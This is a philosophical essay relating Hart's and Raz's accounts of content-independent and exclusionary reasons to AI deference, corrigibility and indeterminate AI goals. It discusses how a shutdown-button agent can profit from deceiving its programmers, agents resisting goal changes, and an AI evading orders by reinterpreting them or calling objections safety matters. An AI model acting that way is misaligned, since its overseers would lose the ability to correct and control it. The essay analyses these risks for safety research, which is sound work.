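# Content-Independent Reasons and Legitimate Authority as a Model for AI Deference

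## Deference, authority and the problem of indeterminate goals

A person who receives an order from someone in authority usually gains a new reason to act, and she would have gained one even if the order had been different. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent because it comes from whoever issued the directive (the order or instruction), and neither its existence nor its weight depends on what the directive says. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the idea its modern form, and Joseph Raz built a theory of legitimate authority around it. Both wrote about law and the state. Their work bears on artificial intelligence because developers want AI systems to follow the directives of particular people, sometimes against the system's own assessment of what is best, and because it may be possible to describe that disposition without first settling what the system's goals are.

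Suppose that an AI manages a research laboratory's computing cluster. A climate simulation has run for nine days and needs six more hours. The operator on duty orders the AI to stop it and gives no explanation. The AI has read the logs and found no fault. It judges that the job should continue, because stopping would waste nine days of computation to free processors that nobody is waiting for. The operator is the principal, the person whose directives the AI is supposed to follow, and the AI is the subject, the one who receives them. Words like "judges" need not imply a view about machine minds. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) lets readers who dislike such talk take "wants" to mean "acts like it wants", and "judges" can be read the same way here.

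### Reasons, authority and power

Most philosophers now use "reason for action" to mean a fact that counts in favour of doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on whether either reason outweighs or otherwise defeats the other. In the cluster, the nine days of work favour letting the simulation finish, while a corrupted input file, if there were one, would favour stopping it. Philosophers call these normative reasons, to distinguish them from motivating reasons, which are the reasons for which someone in fact acts. The two can differ, since the operator's order might be a good reason to stop the job even if the AI stops it only because its training penalised disobedience.

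The order is an odd item on this list because it has nothing to do with the simulation. One way to make sense of it is to treat the operator as an expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons to believe something (such as a doctor's diagnosis), from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. If the operator remarks that the cooling in rack four is failing, she speaks as a theoretical authority. If she tells the AI to stop the job, she claims practical authority. The difference matters most when whoever receives the order is well informed. An AI that treats the order as expert testimony has evidence that something is wrong with the job, but it may discount that evidence and carry on if it has already checked everything the operator could have checked. If it treats the order as an exercise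 of practical authority, the order still counts even after the AI has checked and found nothing wrong. Some philosophers, including Heidi Hurd, find practical authority incoherent and treat political authorities as experts on the duties that people already have.

Authority also differs from power. Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed, and power as the ability to compel compliance by force or threat. A man who hands his wallet to a gunman recognizes the gunman's power over him but does not think the gunman has a right to the money. Similarly, an intruder who steals the operator's password has as much power over the cluster as she does, but has no authority over it. Wolff also distinguishes commands from arguments. If a command merely makes someone notice what he ought to do anyway, he is acknowledging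 a good argument, which a friend could also have given him. For Wolff, obedience means doing what a person tells you to do "because he tells you to do it".

De facto authority is authority in a weaker, purely descriptive sense. A body has it when it keeps order and wins general obedience because many of its subjects think it has the right to rule. A legitimate authority actually has that right. Developers who train an AI to obey whoever uses the operator's account may give that person something like de facto authority over it. Training does not settle whether the person has legitimate authority, which is the question Raz's theory addresses.

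### Shutdown, correction and ordinary instructions

Deference means acting on the principal's directive in place of one's own judgment of what is best. If the AI had already decided to stop the simulation, its compliance would not be evidence of whether it defers. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count an AI as deferring when it leaves certain decisions to humans, possibly even when it believes that it understands better what is right or what they will later prefer. They compare this to a doctor who is sure that a bedridden patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. She expects him to refuse, but the law requires her to ask him and forbids her to slip it in with his other medicines. The doctor knows more medicine than the patient does, so her obligation to defer does not come from his expertise. Critch and Krueger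 also warn that deference can be dangerous, since many people could suffer or die if an AI that ran a city's electrical grid shut it down on one person's word.

An AI may defer on different matters, and an argument for deference on one need not work for the others. The operator might switch off the AI manager, change its design (for instance by retraining it to favour short jobs), or leave it running and unaltered but tell it what to do, as she does when she orders it to stop the simulation. Stopping a job is different from shutting down the AI. Shutdown can also involve more than switching a system off. Critch and Krueger point out that a system driving a car cannot safely just stop acting, and that people usually want a safe handoff of control.

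Most of the technical literature concerns shutdown and redesign, under the name of corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition, which is that a system is corrigible if it cooperates with whatever its makers see as a correction, even though rational agents have incentives, by default, to resist. The paper sets four minimum requirements. The system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

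An agent can have an incentive to resist changes to its goals without being malicious. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U, which ranks outcomes numerically. If its programmers replace U with another function U\*, the agent will pursue U\* from then on, which usually leads to worse outcomes as measured by U. The agent therefore has an incentive to prevent the change, even if it knows that the programmers meant to give it U\* all along.

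Authors use "corrigibility" differently. Thornley studies only whether an agent shuts down when people want it to, whereas Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, extend the term to following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. It is clearer to use "corrigibility" only for shutdown and correction, and "deference" for these and for ordinary instructions.

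### Why an AI's goals may be indeterminate

Training does not let developers choose an AI's goal precisely, and it may not leave the AI with a precise goal either. If developers could make an AI that always did what people wanted, they might hardly need a separate account of deference, because, as Thornley notes, that AI would also shut down when people wanted it to.

A common simple example is a video-game agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, which stayed in the same place throughout training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where it used to be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the agent as having learned to "go to the end of the level"; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as navigating to the coin's original location. Both goals fit what the agent did, but they would lead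 it to different places in a longer level.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem in general form and calls it goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions U and U′ if, on every distribution of situations used in training, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Longer training doesn't remove the ambiguity, yet in other situations the best act under U may differ from the best act under U′. If the cluster AI learned its work from records in which finishing jobs always served the laboratory's research, "finish as many jobs as possible" and "advance the research" would fit those records equally well. But only the first goal would give it a reason to finish a simulation whose results nobody needs any more.

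How much this matters in practice is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that some misdirected learning of this kind may escape detection, but finds no known example near the scale that an argument for catastrophe needs, and many of the examples depend on very simple systems. It also reports that a language model given the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible recognised that it should not pursue this at all costs. One sensible answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act in new situations. Still, the objection is fair against anyone who infers catastrophe directly from the coin example. The case for deference requires only that training will leave some cases unsettled.

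None of this yet shows that an AI's goal is indeterminate. A goal is indeterminate if no fact settles what it is. If some fact settles it but nobody has found that fact, the goal is merely unknown. Before the researchers moved the coin, they could not tell from the agent's training record whether the agent would follow it. The trained network presumably already determined what the agent would do, so the researchers were ignorant of a fact that the test then revealed.

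Saul Kripke's argument about rules illustrates the stronger claim. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks what makes this the right answer, given what she has meant by "plus" until now. Her past sums also fit a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) argues on the same grounds that a language model based solely on finite past uses cannot capture which rule an expression stands for. Searching those uses more carefully would not answer the sceptic, whose complaint is that the uses themselves don't determine the rule.

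With an AI, one can examine the internals as well as the record of behavior. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment with up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each trained on one of two tasks. The experimenters fed the raw weights to a second classifier, which could not tell which task a network had learned. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly and that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. The experiment does not establish this much, because the two tasks used data from different distributions, and one might still tell the networks apart by running them on those data. The classifier may also have missed information that the weights contain.

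Real indeterminacy is more plausible when the behaviour itself has no pattern. Suppose the cluster AI is asked whether to finish simulations that nobody needs, and its answer changes with trivial changes of wording. Suppose also that nothing in its internal workings marks one answer as the considered one. Then there may be no fact about whether its goal is to finish jobs or to advance the research, in which case a better instrument would not find one.

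### Specifying deference by its source

Open goals make it hard to secure deference in the obvious way, by adding it to the goals as one more thing to value. Soares and colleagues examine an agent that gets value c for shutting down when someone presses its button, and otherwise gets the value of its ordinary work. Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary work is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves them alone. The agent can cut that probability to 0.1 by deceiving them, but this reduces the value of its work to 9. Leaving them alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, and deceiving them has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so the agent does better by deceiving them whenever c is below 7.75. If the agent could instead raise the probability of a press to 0.9 with the same reduction in the value of its work, it would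 do better by raising it whenever c is above 10.25.

Setting c at 10 removes both temptations, but only because the work is worth 10. If it were worth 20, the agent would again gain from deception. Soares and colleagues match the shutdown payoff to the utility available when nobody presses the button. Whoever sets c must therefore know how much the agent values its ordinary goal, and if that goal is indeterminate, there may be no such figure.

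This indeterminacy makes it appealing to specify deference by its source. The specification would state who may direct the AI and on what matters, and would require the AI to follow those directives, but leave open what it pursues the rest of the time. The order to stop the simulation would then bind the AI whether its goal is finished jobs or good research, and even if no fact determines which. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (February 2026) recommends corrigibility on similar grounds, as a "universally neutral" target that spares designers from specifying the whole of human value. Nayebi's agent gives the most weight to a reward for waiting for human approval, and that reward is the same whatever action awaits approval. But Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent. To guarantee the benefit, Nayebi has to assume, among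 other things, a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever going ahead looks worse than stopping.

An AI's disposition to defer also comes from finite training, so a sceptic as thorough as Kripke's could ask what fixes the meaning of "stop" or "operator". If every rule were indeterminate, deference would have the same problem as goals. The proposal therefore needs a more limited indeterminacy, which leaves broad goals open in new cases but not who the principal is or what a plain directive means.

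Whether the hope is justified depends on whether an AI's deference fits the philosophers' model, so that the operator's order gives the AI a content-independent reason to stop the job, and, if it does, on what makes her authority legitimate. Raz's answer to the second question is, roughly, that an authority is legitimate when its subjects conform better to the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by following their own judgment. On that view, the operator has authority over the simulation only if the AI does better by relying on her than on its own reading of the logs. That seems to require a determinate fact about her competence, measured against reasons that the AI's open goals may not supply. It may also require the AI to make a judgment about her, and deference was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

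## What makes a reason content-independent

### From Hobbes to Raz

An operator who orders an AI to stop a simulation may use the same words as a colleague who only advises stopping it. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes thought that this shared wording led people to confuse command with counsel (his word for advice), and he distinguished them by the reason the speaker offers. Someone who commands says "Do this" without expecting any "other reason than the will of him that says it", while someone who counsels argues from the hearer's benefit. In his examples from scripture, "Sell all thou hast" is counsel, because the reason for selling is the treasure in heaven that will follow. Jesus telling his disciples to fetch an ass and her colt is a command, because their reason is their master's will. Hobbes also held that people command for their own benefit. A parent who sends a tired child to bed is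 a counterexample, but the definition doesn't depend on that claim.

Hart used the idea in "Legal and Moral Obligation" (1958) and hoped it would be "self-explanatory", according to N. P. Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* (2017). Adams adds that Hart's notebooks describe the thought that a rule could bind because of its source as "revelatory". Hart gave a fuller treatment in "Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons" (1982). There he criticises Jeremy Bentham for treating a command as a statement about the speaker's wishes, so that "Kill the robber" was short for "My will is that you kill the robber". Hart replies that someone who uses the imperative implies such a wish but does not state it. He also compares commands with other utterances that get people to act. "Boo" makes a person jump whether or not she grasps anyone's intention, and "Your house is on fire" sends her home because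 of the fire. Someone who issues a command, however, intends the hearer to recognise his intention and treat it as at least one of her reasons for doing what he says.

*Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?* (Gur 2011) quotes Hart's definition in full. A commander may order many actions that have nothing in common, yet he intends each order to be a reason for the action it names. He therefore intends it to be a reason "independently of the nature or character of the actions to be done". Ordinary reasons, by contrast, have what Hart calls a connection of content with the action. If I shut the window to keep out the cold, for example, shutting it is a means to keeping warm.

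In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz calls a reason content-independent if there is "no direct connection" between it and the action it is a reason for. The reason is the apparently extraneous fact that someone in authority has said to do it. The same authority may order me to leave the room or to stay in it, and I will have a reason to comply either way.

Both definitions convey the idea, but neither is precise enough to sort cases. Hart's describes what commanders intend, but a stranger who tells a child to go to bed has the same intention and gives her no reason to go. Flanigan (2019) remarks in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?* that intention seems largely beside the point. Raz's definition depends on the word "direct". In one respect, an order to stop the simulation is as directly connected with stopping it as anything could be, since the order names that action. And if stopping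 the job would free a technician to repair a pump and so prevent a flood, preventing the flood is an ordinary reason based on the merits of stopping, even though its connection with stopping is very indirect. Neither author specifies which features of a reason have to be independent of content, or what sort of thing can have content.

### Adams's container account

Adams starts from what a content-independent reason does depend on, which is who gives the command rather than what the command says. A parent tells her child to go to bed, and when the child asks why, the parent answers "Because I told you to" without mentioning the benefits of sleep. If the parent says "Eat your peas" instead, the content is different but the source is the same, and the child still has a reason to obey. If a stranger says "Go to bed", the content is the same as in the original case but the source is different,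 and the child has no such reason.

To generalise from this, Adams calls the command a container. A command is a speech act, something done by speaking, and its content is the action it refers to. We can distinguish the features of the speech act, such as who performed it, from the features of the action. The fact that exercise makes people healthier is also a reason, but it has no container, because neither of its parts, exercise and health, refers to anything. Adams concludes that this reason is neither content-independent nor content-dependent, because the distinction applies only to reasons with a container among their parts.

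Adams requires only that a reason's existence and weight not vary with the content. The action it favours does vary, and has to, because a reason that was independent of its content in every respect would not be a reason to do anything in particular. The legal philosopher Paul Markwick had made this point against earlier accounts, and Adams accepts it. On the full definition, a reason is content-independent if and only if it has a container as a constituent part and changing the content of that container changes neither whether the agent has the reason nor how much it weighs. If changing the content changes either of these, the reason is content-dependent.

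A little notation makes the parent's case easier to check. Let w(s, c) be the weight of the reason that a source s gives by commanding an action c, with zero meaning that there is no reason. Then

w(parent, bed) = w(parent, peas) > 0, and w(stranger, bed) = 0.

The favoured action is c in every case. The stranger gives the child no reason to go to bed, though his remark may well give her a reason to do something else, such as telling her parents about him. The same is true of the cluster if the operator has authority over it. If she had ordered the AI to start a backup, it would have had an equally weighty reason to start one, but a visitor who calls out "Stop the simulation" gives it no reason to stop.

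On Adams's account, all of one person's orders carry the same weight as reasons. An order to evacuate the building matters more than an order to tidy a desk because there are other reasons to leave. If there is a fire, the fire is a very strong reason to leave, and the order adds the same weight that it would have added to tidying. Adams makes a similar point about the law against murder. If there is a general obligation to obey the law, people have a content-independent reason to comply, because it is the law, as well as the far more important reason that murder is wrong. Content-independent reasons can also be outweighed, including those given by the parent's command and the operator's.

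The equality in the notation can't hold for every possible c, though. Raz says that the authority's word is a reason "within certain limits", and the operator's authority over computing jobs presumably doesn't extend to the laboratory's payroll. If she orders the AI to double her salary, the source is the same and the reason has gone. Adams says only that content bears indirectly on the scope of an authority, and leaves the topic there. The natural repair is to say that the weight stays constant across the matters on which the source has authority, and is zero elsewhere. That preserves the point of the distinction, because within those matters nobody has to ask whether the order is a good one. But it does mean that someone must look at the content in order to tell whether an order falls within the range. (Wicked orders raise a harder problem, since there it is the badness of the content that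 seems to cancel the reason.)

### Does every reason pass the test?

Markwick argued that content-independence is too common to be useful. In *Law and Content-Independent Reasons* (2000), he considers a condition that Flanigan sets out as follows. Suppose that an act φ has some property F, and that its having F is a reason to do it. This reason is content-independent if and only if, for any other act µ, there would be a reason to do µ if µ had F. Being required by law seems to satisfy this condition, but so does maximising utility. If finishing the simulation would maximise utility, that is a reason to finish it, and if deleting the simulation would maximise utility, that would be a reason to delete it. Likewise, causing unnecessary suffering is a reason against any act that causes it. Yet these are standard examples of reasons that depend on content. If they are content-independent, it is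 hard to see which reasons are not, and the term no longer identifies anything special about orders.

Adams answers that Markwick misidentifies the content of a reason. Markwick takes it to be the action the reason favours, whereas Adams takes it to be the content of something that forms part of the reason. The fact that finishing the job would maximise utility does not include a container (something that has content), so it fails the first step of Adams's definition.

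Adams argues that the reason itself is not a container, because reasons are facts, and facts have no content, although our statements of them do. The fact that the parent commanded the child has a command as one of its parts, and the command, not the fact, has content. He admits that this argument depends on reasons being facts. If they are propositions or mental states, as some philosophers think, he is not sure he has a case against Markwick.

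The definition reflects a real difference, though it may look like mere stipulation, particularly as Adams declines to define "container" and relies on common sense to recognise one. The difference lies in what would have to change for another action to have the relevant property. Deletion would maximise utility only if its merits changed, perhaps because the data were corrupt or the disk space was urgently needed. But the operator could make deletion the thing she ordered just by saying "delete" instead of "stop", even if its merits stayed exactly the same. Markwick's condition hides this difference because applying it means supposing that the new act has the property, without considering how it came to have it.

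Flanigan responds to Markwick in another way, by conceding that content-independence is not distinctive of legal reasons and arguing that it is interesting all the same. It would be informative to learn that an act's being required by law gives us a reason to do it, just as it would be informative to learn that an act's maximising utility does. Flanigan explains the idea in terms of grounding, the relation that holds when one fact makes another fact the case without causing it. That an apple is golden and that it is delicious together ground the fact that it is golden and delicious. The claim about law is then that two facts jointly ground a third:

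[The law has some properties P] and [the law demands that S φ] together ground [S has a reason to φ].

No fact about φ-ing itself completes the explanation. In some cases this grounding test gives a clearer verdict than varying the content does. Flanigan imagines that Moses's tablets merely record what God has already forbidden. An Israelite then has a reason not to kill, but the reason comes from God's prohibition, and the writing on the tablets adds nothing to it. If we vary what the tablets say but keep them accurate, there will always be a reason to do what they say, so they come close to passing Adams's test. Grounding explains why they should not pass. An operator whose orders only reported, accurately, what the AI already had reason to do would be in the same position as the tablets.

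Adams's definition is still more useful to a designer, who needs to know what can change in an order without changing whether the AI should count it as a reason. Flanigan's definition also requires that the order itself contribute to the reason.

### Intention instead of content

Sciaraffa's *On Content-Independent Reasons* (2008) makes a more radical proposal, which is to define these reasons without mentioning content. It starts from Hart's observation that commanders intend people to do as they say and to do it because they said so. Adams calls this a reflexive intention. As Adams presents the proposal, you have a content-independent reason to do something if and only if someone's reflexive intention is a reason for you to do it. Sciaraffa therefore regards the name "content-independent" as a misnomer.

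Adams agrees that reflexive intentions are characteristic of commands, but he offers a case of a content-independent reason without such an intention. A man works at an investment fund that his mother runs, and he advises her to buy a certain stock because he thinks it is a good investment. She can see that it is a bad one, but she buys it anyway, hoping to mend their difficult relationship. She would have had the same reason to buy any other stock he recommended, but no reason to buy this one if another employee had recommended it. Her reason depends on the source of the advice and not on its content, even though her son never intended his say-so to be her reason. She may have acted badly all things considered, since she is deceiving him and risking the fund's money, but this shows only that her reason was outweighed.

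Adams also mentions a cup that was a gift from someone you love. You may have a reason to drink from it whatever it holds, even though nobody commanded you to. That reason can be outweighed, for example if the cup holds poison. Similarly, you may have a reason to follow an ancestor's map if you want to follow in her footsteps and don't mind whether the map is accurate.

These cases show that content-independence and reflexive intention do not always occur together. The intention still matters to authority, as Adams acknowledges, because to obey in the strict sense is to do something because someone commanded it, which requires a command. Suppose the operator mutters "that job ought to be stopped" while reading the logs. An AI that stops the job in response may have pleased her, but it has not obeyed her, because she gave no order. So Adams has the better definition of content-independence,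 but anyone who wants to know when an AI is obeying still needs to consider the reflexive intention that interests Sciaraffa.

### Threats, advice, requests and promises

Commands share their form with several other speech acts, and content-independence separates them less neatly than one might hope.

Adams classes the reason a threat gives as content-dependent, even though a threat looks like a command with a penalty attached. A robber who says "Give me your wallet or I will kill you" gives you a very strong reason to hand it over. If he threatens only to poke you weakly in the arm, you have hardly any reason at all. The penalty is part of what he says, so changing the content changes the weight of the reason. A threat does resemble an order in that he could demand your watch instead, with the same penalty, and your reason would be just as strong. But the threat's force comes from the harm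 and how likely he is to inflict it, so a second, equally credible robber would give you the same reason. Raz instead holds that threats are content-independent reasons to believe something and are not reasons for action at all.

Advice is the standard example of a content-dependent reason because, as Hobbes saw, it normally counts only if it is good. The son's stock tip shows that the same advice can also be a content-independent reason. In a more ordinary example, the mother has a reason to tell her son, rather than someone else, whether she took his advice, even if the advice was bad.

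Expert advice is harder to classify. If a good doctor says that a patient has measles, the patient has a reason to believe it, and he would have had a similar reason to believe he had mumps if she had said that. Adams, like Hart, allows that reasons for belief can be content-independent in this way, though Andrei Marmor disagrees. If Adams and Hart are right, content-independence cannot by itself distinguish an operator who gives orders from one who gives reliable reports.

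It is less disputed that requests give content-independent reasons. If a friend asks for a lift to the station, her asking is a reason to drive her there, and it would have been a reason to drive her to the airport if she had asked for that. An order differs from a request because the person giving it claims to impose an obligation. Many philosophers explain this by saying that an order has exclusionary force, which means it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A reason can be content-independent without having this force.

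Promises have the same structure, except that the person bound by a promise is also the one who makes it. Suppose the laboratory's director promised the climate team that their simulation would run to the end. She then has a reason to let it finish, and she would have had a reason to run a different simulation if she had promised that instead. If the team later demands that she keep her word, her reason still comes from the promise, not the demand. Flanigan uses a case of this kind to show that a legitimate demand may add nothing to the reason for meeting it, because the promise would have been a reason without the demand. An order may likewise create no new reason and only remind someone of one they already have.

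### Neutrality about the AI's goals

Content-independence makes deference partly neutral about the AI's goals. If those goals are indeterminate, there may be no fact about how good stopping the simulation would be by the AI's own standards. But the AI can still have a content-independent reason to stop, because the existence and weight of such a reason don't depend on the merits of the action it favours.

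The content of an order still determines which action a content-independent reason supports, so the AI must know what the operator ordered. "Stop the simulation" might mean killing the process at once, which would lose nine days of work, or saving its state first, which would lose almost nothing. A sensible human assistant would guess that the operator meant the second, partly by asking what the operator could want and what would be a waste. So considerations of merit, though excluded from the weight of the order, can still affect how the AI interprets it. This need not defeat the purpose of excluding them, because interpretation depends on the merits as the operator sees them, and there may well be a fact about those even if the AI's own goals are indeterminate. But an AI that interpreted every unwelcome order as meaning something more agreeable would be following its own judgment while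 appearing to defer.

The AI also has to know who gave the order. It will usually encounter the order as a line of text in a queue or a log, which is only a record. Flanigan compares an official book of a king's decrees with a private observer's notebook copy. If the decrees bind, one can loosely say that the official book forbids something, meaning that the king does. The notebook's contents don't explain what the king's subjects must do, even if every entry is correct. Similarly, the words "operator: terminate job" in a log give the AI no reason to terminate the job unless they stand for an order that the operator gave. Forged messages are therefore a more serious problem than foolish ones for an AI that relies on sources.

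Finally, nothing so far explains why the operator's word should count at all. Gur separates two claims that are often both called content-independence. In the strong form, the mere fact that the law requires something is a reason to do it. In the weak form, the reason comes from something other than the merits of the required act, such as the fairness of the procedure that produced the law, or the lawmakers' being better placed to decide. Gur illustrates the weak form with an example from Raz, in which a chess club's committee limits members to three guests at social functions. The case for following the rule rests on the value of letting the committee run the club's affairs. It has little to do with whether three is a good number of guests, since the same value would support a limit of two or five.

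The weak claim is much easier to defend. As Gur says, people can't create reasons simply by requiring things of one another. He still finds the strong claim useful for describing how people inside a practice reason. Members of the club may well treat the committee's say-so as sufficient and never think about why the committee should be in charge. Similarly, it might be entirely accurate to describe an AI as treating the operator's say-so as a reason, but that wouldn't show that the operator's orders really are reasons. Whether they are depends on P in Flanigan's formula, the properties that give the demand any force it has, and a definition of content-independence doesn't specify P.

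Philosophers who doubt that there is a general obligation to obey the law often press this point with a stop sign in a flat desert, a case Adams discusses. It is broad daylight, the driver can see for miles, and nobody is coming. Stopping has no merits and wastes petrol. If she has a reason to stop, it must come from some feature of the law other than what it requires here, and it is hard to say which. The cluster AI is in a similar position, since it has checked the logs and found no fault with the job. Even if the operator's standing gives it a reason to stop, so far there is no guarantee that this reason outweighs nine days of computation.

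## How a directive displaces the agent's own judgment

The nine days of computation could outweigh the operator's order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value of finishing the simulation is a reason of weight 8 to continue, the order is a reason of weight 5 to stop, and the electricity saved by stopping is a further reason of weight 1. An AI that weighs everything finds 8 for continuing and 6 for stopping, so it continues. It has given the order its full weight, but it hasn't deferred to the operator, because it acted on its own judgment of what is best.

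Requests often work like this. A friend who asks for a lift expects you to weigh the trip against whatever else you have to do. Giving the order more weight would not change how it works. With a weight of 8, it would outweigh this simulation but still lose to one worth 10. Deference therefore needs a second feature besides content-independence, and Hart and Raz described that feature differently.

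### Peremptory and exclusionary reasons

In a 1982 essay, Hart called the reasons that commanders mean to give "peremptory". On Hart's account, a commander intends the hearer to be guided by his will instead of by her own deliberation about the merits of the act. He means the order to cut off that deliberation, not to be a reason within it, even the strongest one. An AI that treated the operator's order as peremptory would not compare 8 with 6 at all.

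Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. It is a second-order reason because it is about other reasons, whereas a first-order reason favours or opposes an action. In one of his examples, which Himma (2024) quotes in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment. She doesn't think it is a bad investment, but she turns it down because she has had a long and upsetting day and doesn't trust her judgment. Her tiredness is a reason for her not to act on her own view of the investment that night, even though it has no bearing on how good the investment is.

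On Raz's account, an order gives its subject both a first-order reason to do what the order says and an exclusionary reason not to act on certain reasons for doing something else. Raz calls the combination a protected reason, and Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, compares it to a molecule made of two atoms. Raz's example is Jeremy, a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend urges him to refuse. Jeremy admits the friend may be right about the merits, but he thinks the order means it is not for him to act on them.

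Moore distinguishes three senses of "exclude". In the heuristic sense, the AI has a reason not to think about the nine days of work. In the motivational sense, it may think about them but has a reason not to act on them. In the justificatory sense, the nine days no longer count towards what it would be right to do. Raz always said he meant the motivational sense. He rejected the heuristic one because going through the excluded arguments for amusement does no harm, as long as one doesn't trust the result enough to act on it.

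Hart's idea that an order cuts off deliberation is closer to the heuristic sense, and the difference between his view and Raz's would show in an AI that writes out its reasoning. Suppose the AI is ordered to stop, writes that stopping will waste nine days of computation, and then stops. If it was really reconsidering what to do, it failed to treat the order as peremptory, but it may still have done all that Raz asks. Developers have some reason to prefer Raz's version, because an AI that is not allowed to think about an order's drawbacks cannot warn the operator about them.

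### What the order excludes

If the order excludes the value of finishing the simulation, the AI has 6 in favor of stopping and nothing against it, so it stops. The order needs no extra weight for this, and the AI would stop even if finishing the simulation were worth 80.

Excluding the value of the job from the AI's deliberation makes deference less dependent on the AI's goals. If those goals are indeterminate, there may be no fact about whether finishing the simulation has a weight of 8 or of 3. An AI that weighs the order to stop against the job should continue if the weight is 8 and stop if it is 3, so there may be no fact about what it should do. If the order excludes the value of the job, the AI should stop in both cases.

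Raz's preemption thesis adds that an authoritative directive replaces some of the subject's reasons rather than adding to them. His model is an arbitrator to whom two people submit a dispute. She considers the reasons on each side, and her decision replaces those reasons for both parties. If the winner counted both the decision and the arguments behind it, he would be counting those arguments twice. The loser can't reopen the dispute by showing that she weighed the arguments badly, because a decision that bound people only when it was correct would not settle the dispute. In the cluster, the operator was supposed to consider the electricity as well as the value of the job. Preemption therefore removes the 1 as well as the 8, leaving only the order's 5. The AI still stops, but it no longer counts the electricity twice.

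Exclusion has a limited scope. In another of Raz's examples, Colin promises his wife that he will decide about their son's education only on the basis of the son's interests. The promise excludes Colin's wish to quit his job and write a book, which he could not do if he had to pay school fees, but he may still consider the boy's unhappiness at a particular school. According to Moore, Heuer's *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (2023) ties the scope of an exclusionary reason to the nature of the first-order reason it protects. On that approach, the operator's order would exclude reasons about how best to use the cluster, because she is there to decide how it is used.

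Suppose that stopping the simulation would also shut down a program on the same machine that monitors a patient in the university clinic. The danger to the patient is a reason of weight 20 to continue. It has nothing to do with the efficient use of processors, so the order does not exclude it. Because 20 is more than the 6 for stopping, the AI keeps the job running and ideally tells the operator why. A reason outside the scope of an order always counts, but it can be outweighed. If stopping would merely inconvenience the clinic, with a weight of 3, the AI should stop, because 3 is less than 6. If the AI could also count the excluded reason of weight 8, it would have 11 for continuing and should keep the job running.

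The AI must therefore use some judgment to sort the reasons an order excludes from those it doesn't. An AI that described every objection to an order as a safety matter could evade the order without admitting that it was disobeying.

### Wolff's objection from autonomy

Wolff thinks that nobody should give up their own judgment in this way, because people have a duty to be autonomous. Being autonomous, on his view, means taking responsibility for what you do by deciding for yourself what is right. This duty rules out obedience in Wolff's sense, so he concludes that no state could have legitimate authority over autonomous people. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, calls this an a priori form of anarchism, to distinguish it from the more modest view that the arguments offered so far for obeying the law have failed. Gur also notes a practical danger, which is that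 people who submit to authority lose their sense of responsibility. The psychologist Stanley Milgram thought this was the most far-reaching effect of submission.

Raz accepts that people should judge for themselves what they ought to do, but he denies that they must therefore always act on their own assessment of the merits. A person can judge that, on some matter, it would be better not to act on that assessment. Ann judges this about her investment, and nobody would say that she has abdicated responsibility by going to bed. Similarly, a patient who recognizes how little medicine he knows may decide to follow his doctor's instructions. He uses his judgment in deciding to follow them, even though he doesn't then act on his own opinion of each pill.

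The reply shows that obedience and autonomy are compatible in principle. But Gur argues that even if Raz's theory succeeds, the tension remains, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. The patient still decides whether to defer but gives up control over the particular decisions. The scope of exclusion limits this loss, since someone who has agreed to follow orders about using a machine is still responsible for noticing the patient in the clinic.

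It isn't clear that an AI has a duty of autonomy. Milgram's worry still applies, because an AI that excluded every reason except the order would do whatever harm a careless operator told it to do. In reply, Raz defends obedience as the result of the subject's own judgment that it is better to obey. Whether an AI would have to make such a judgment about its operator is a separate question.

### Exclusion and simple weighing

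Moore debated exclusionary reasons with Raz on and off from the 1980s and concluded that orders do not give them. An officer who orders Jeremy to take the van cares whether he takes it but seldom why, so the order does not normally forbid a motive. According to Moore, people who think of orders as excluding other considerations have the justificatory sense in mind, in which the tradesman's loss no longer counts towards what it is right for Jeremy to do. He thinks they are mistaken, because valid reasons always keep their weight. If the nine days of work favoured continuing before the operator spoke, they favour it just as much afterwards.

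On this view, reasons that seem to have been excluded have usually just been outweighed. Moore illustrates this with a comparison that Raz himself suggested to him. Someone standing in front of a dam sees no water until the level rises above the top of the wall, but all the water behind the wall contributes to that level.

Raz agreed that other reasons keep their weight when an order is given, so he kept to the motivational sense, in which the investment is as good as it was but Ann has a reason not to act on her view of it. His defenders can add that an officer does have reason to care about motives. If Jeremy took the van only because he approved of the plan, the officer cannot rely on him to follow orders he disapproves of.

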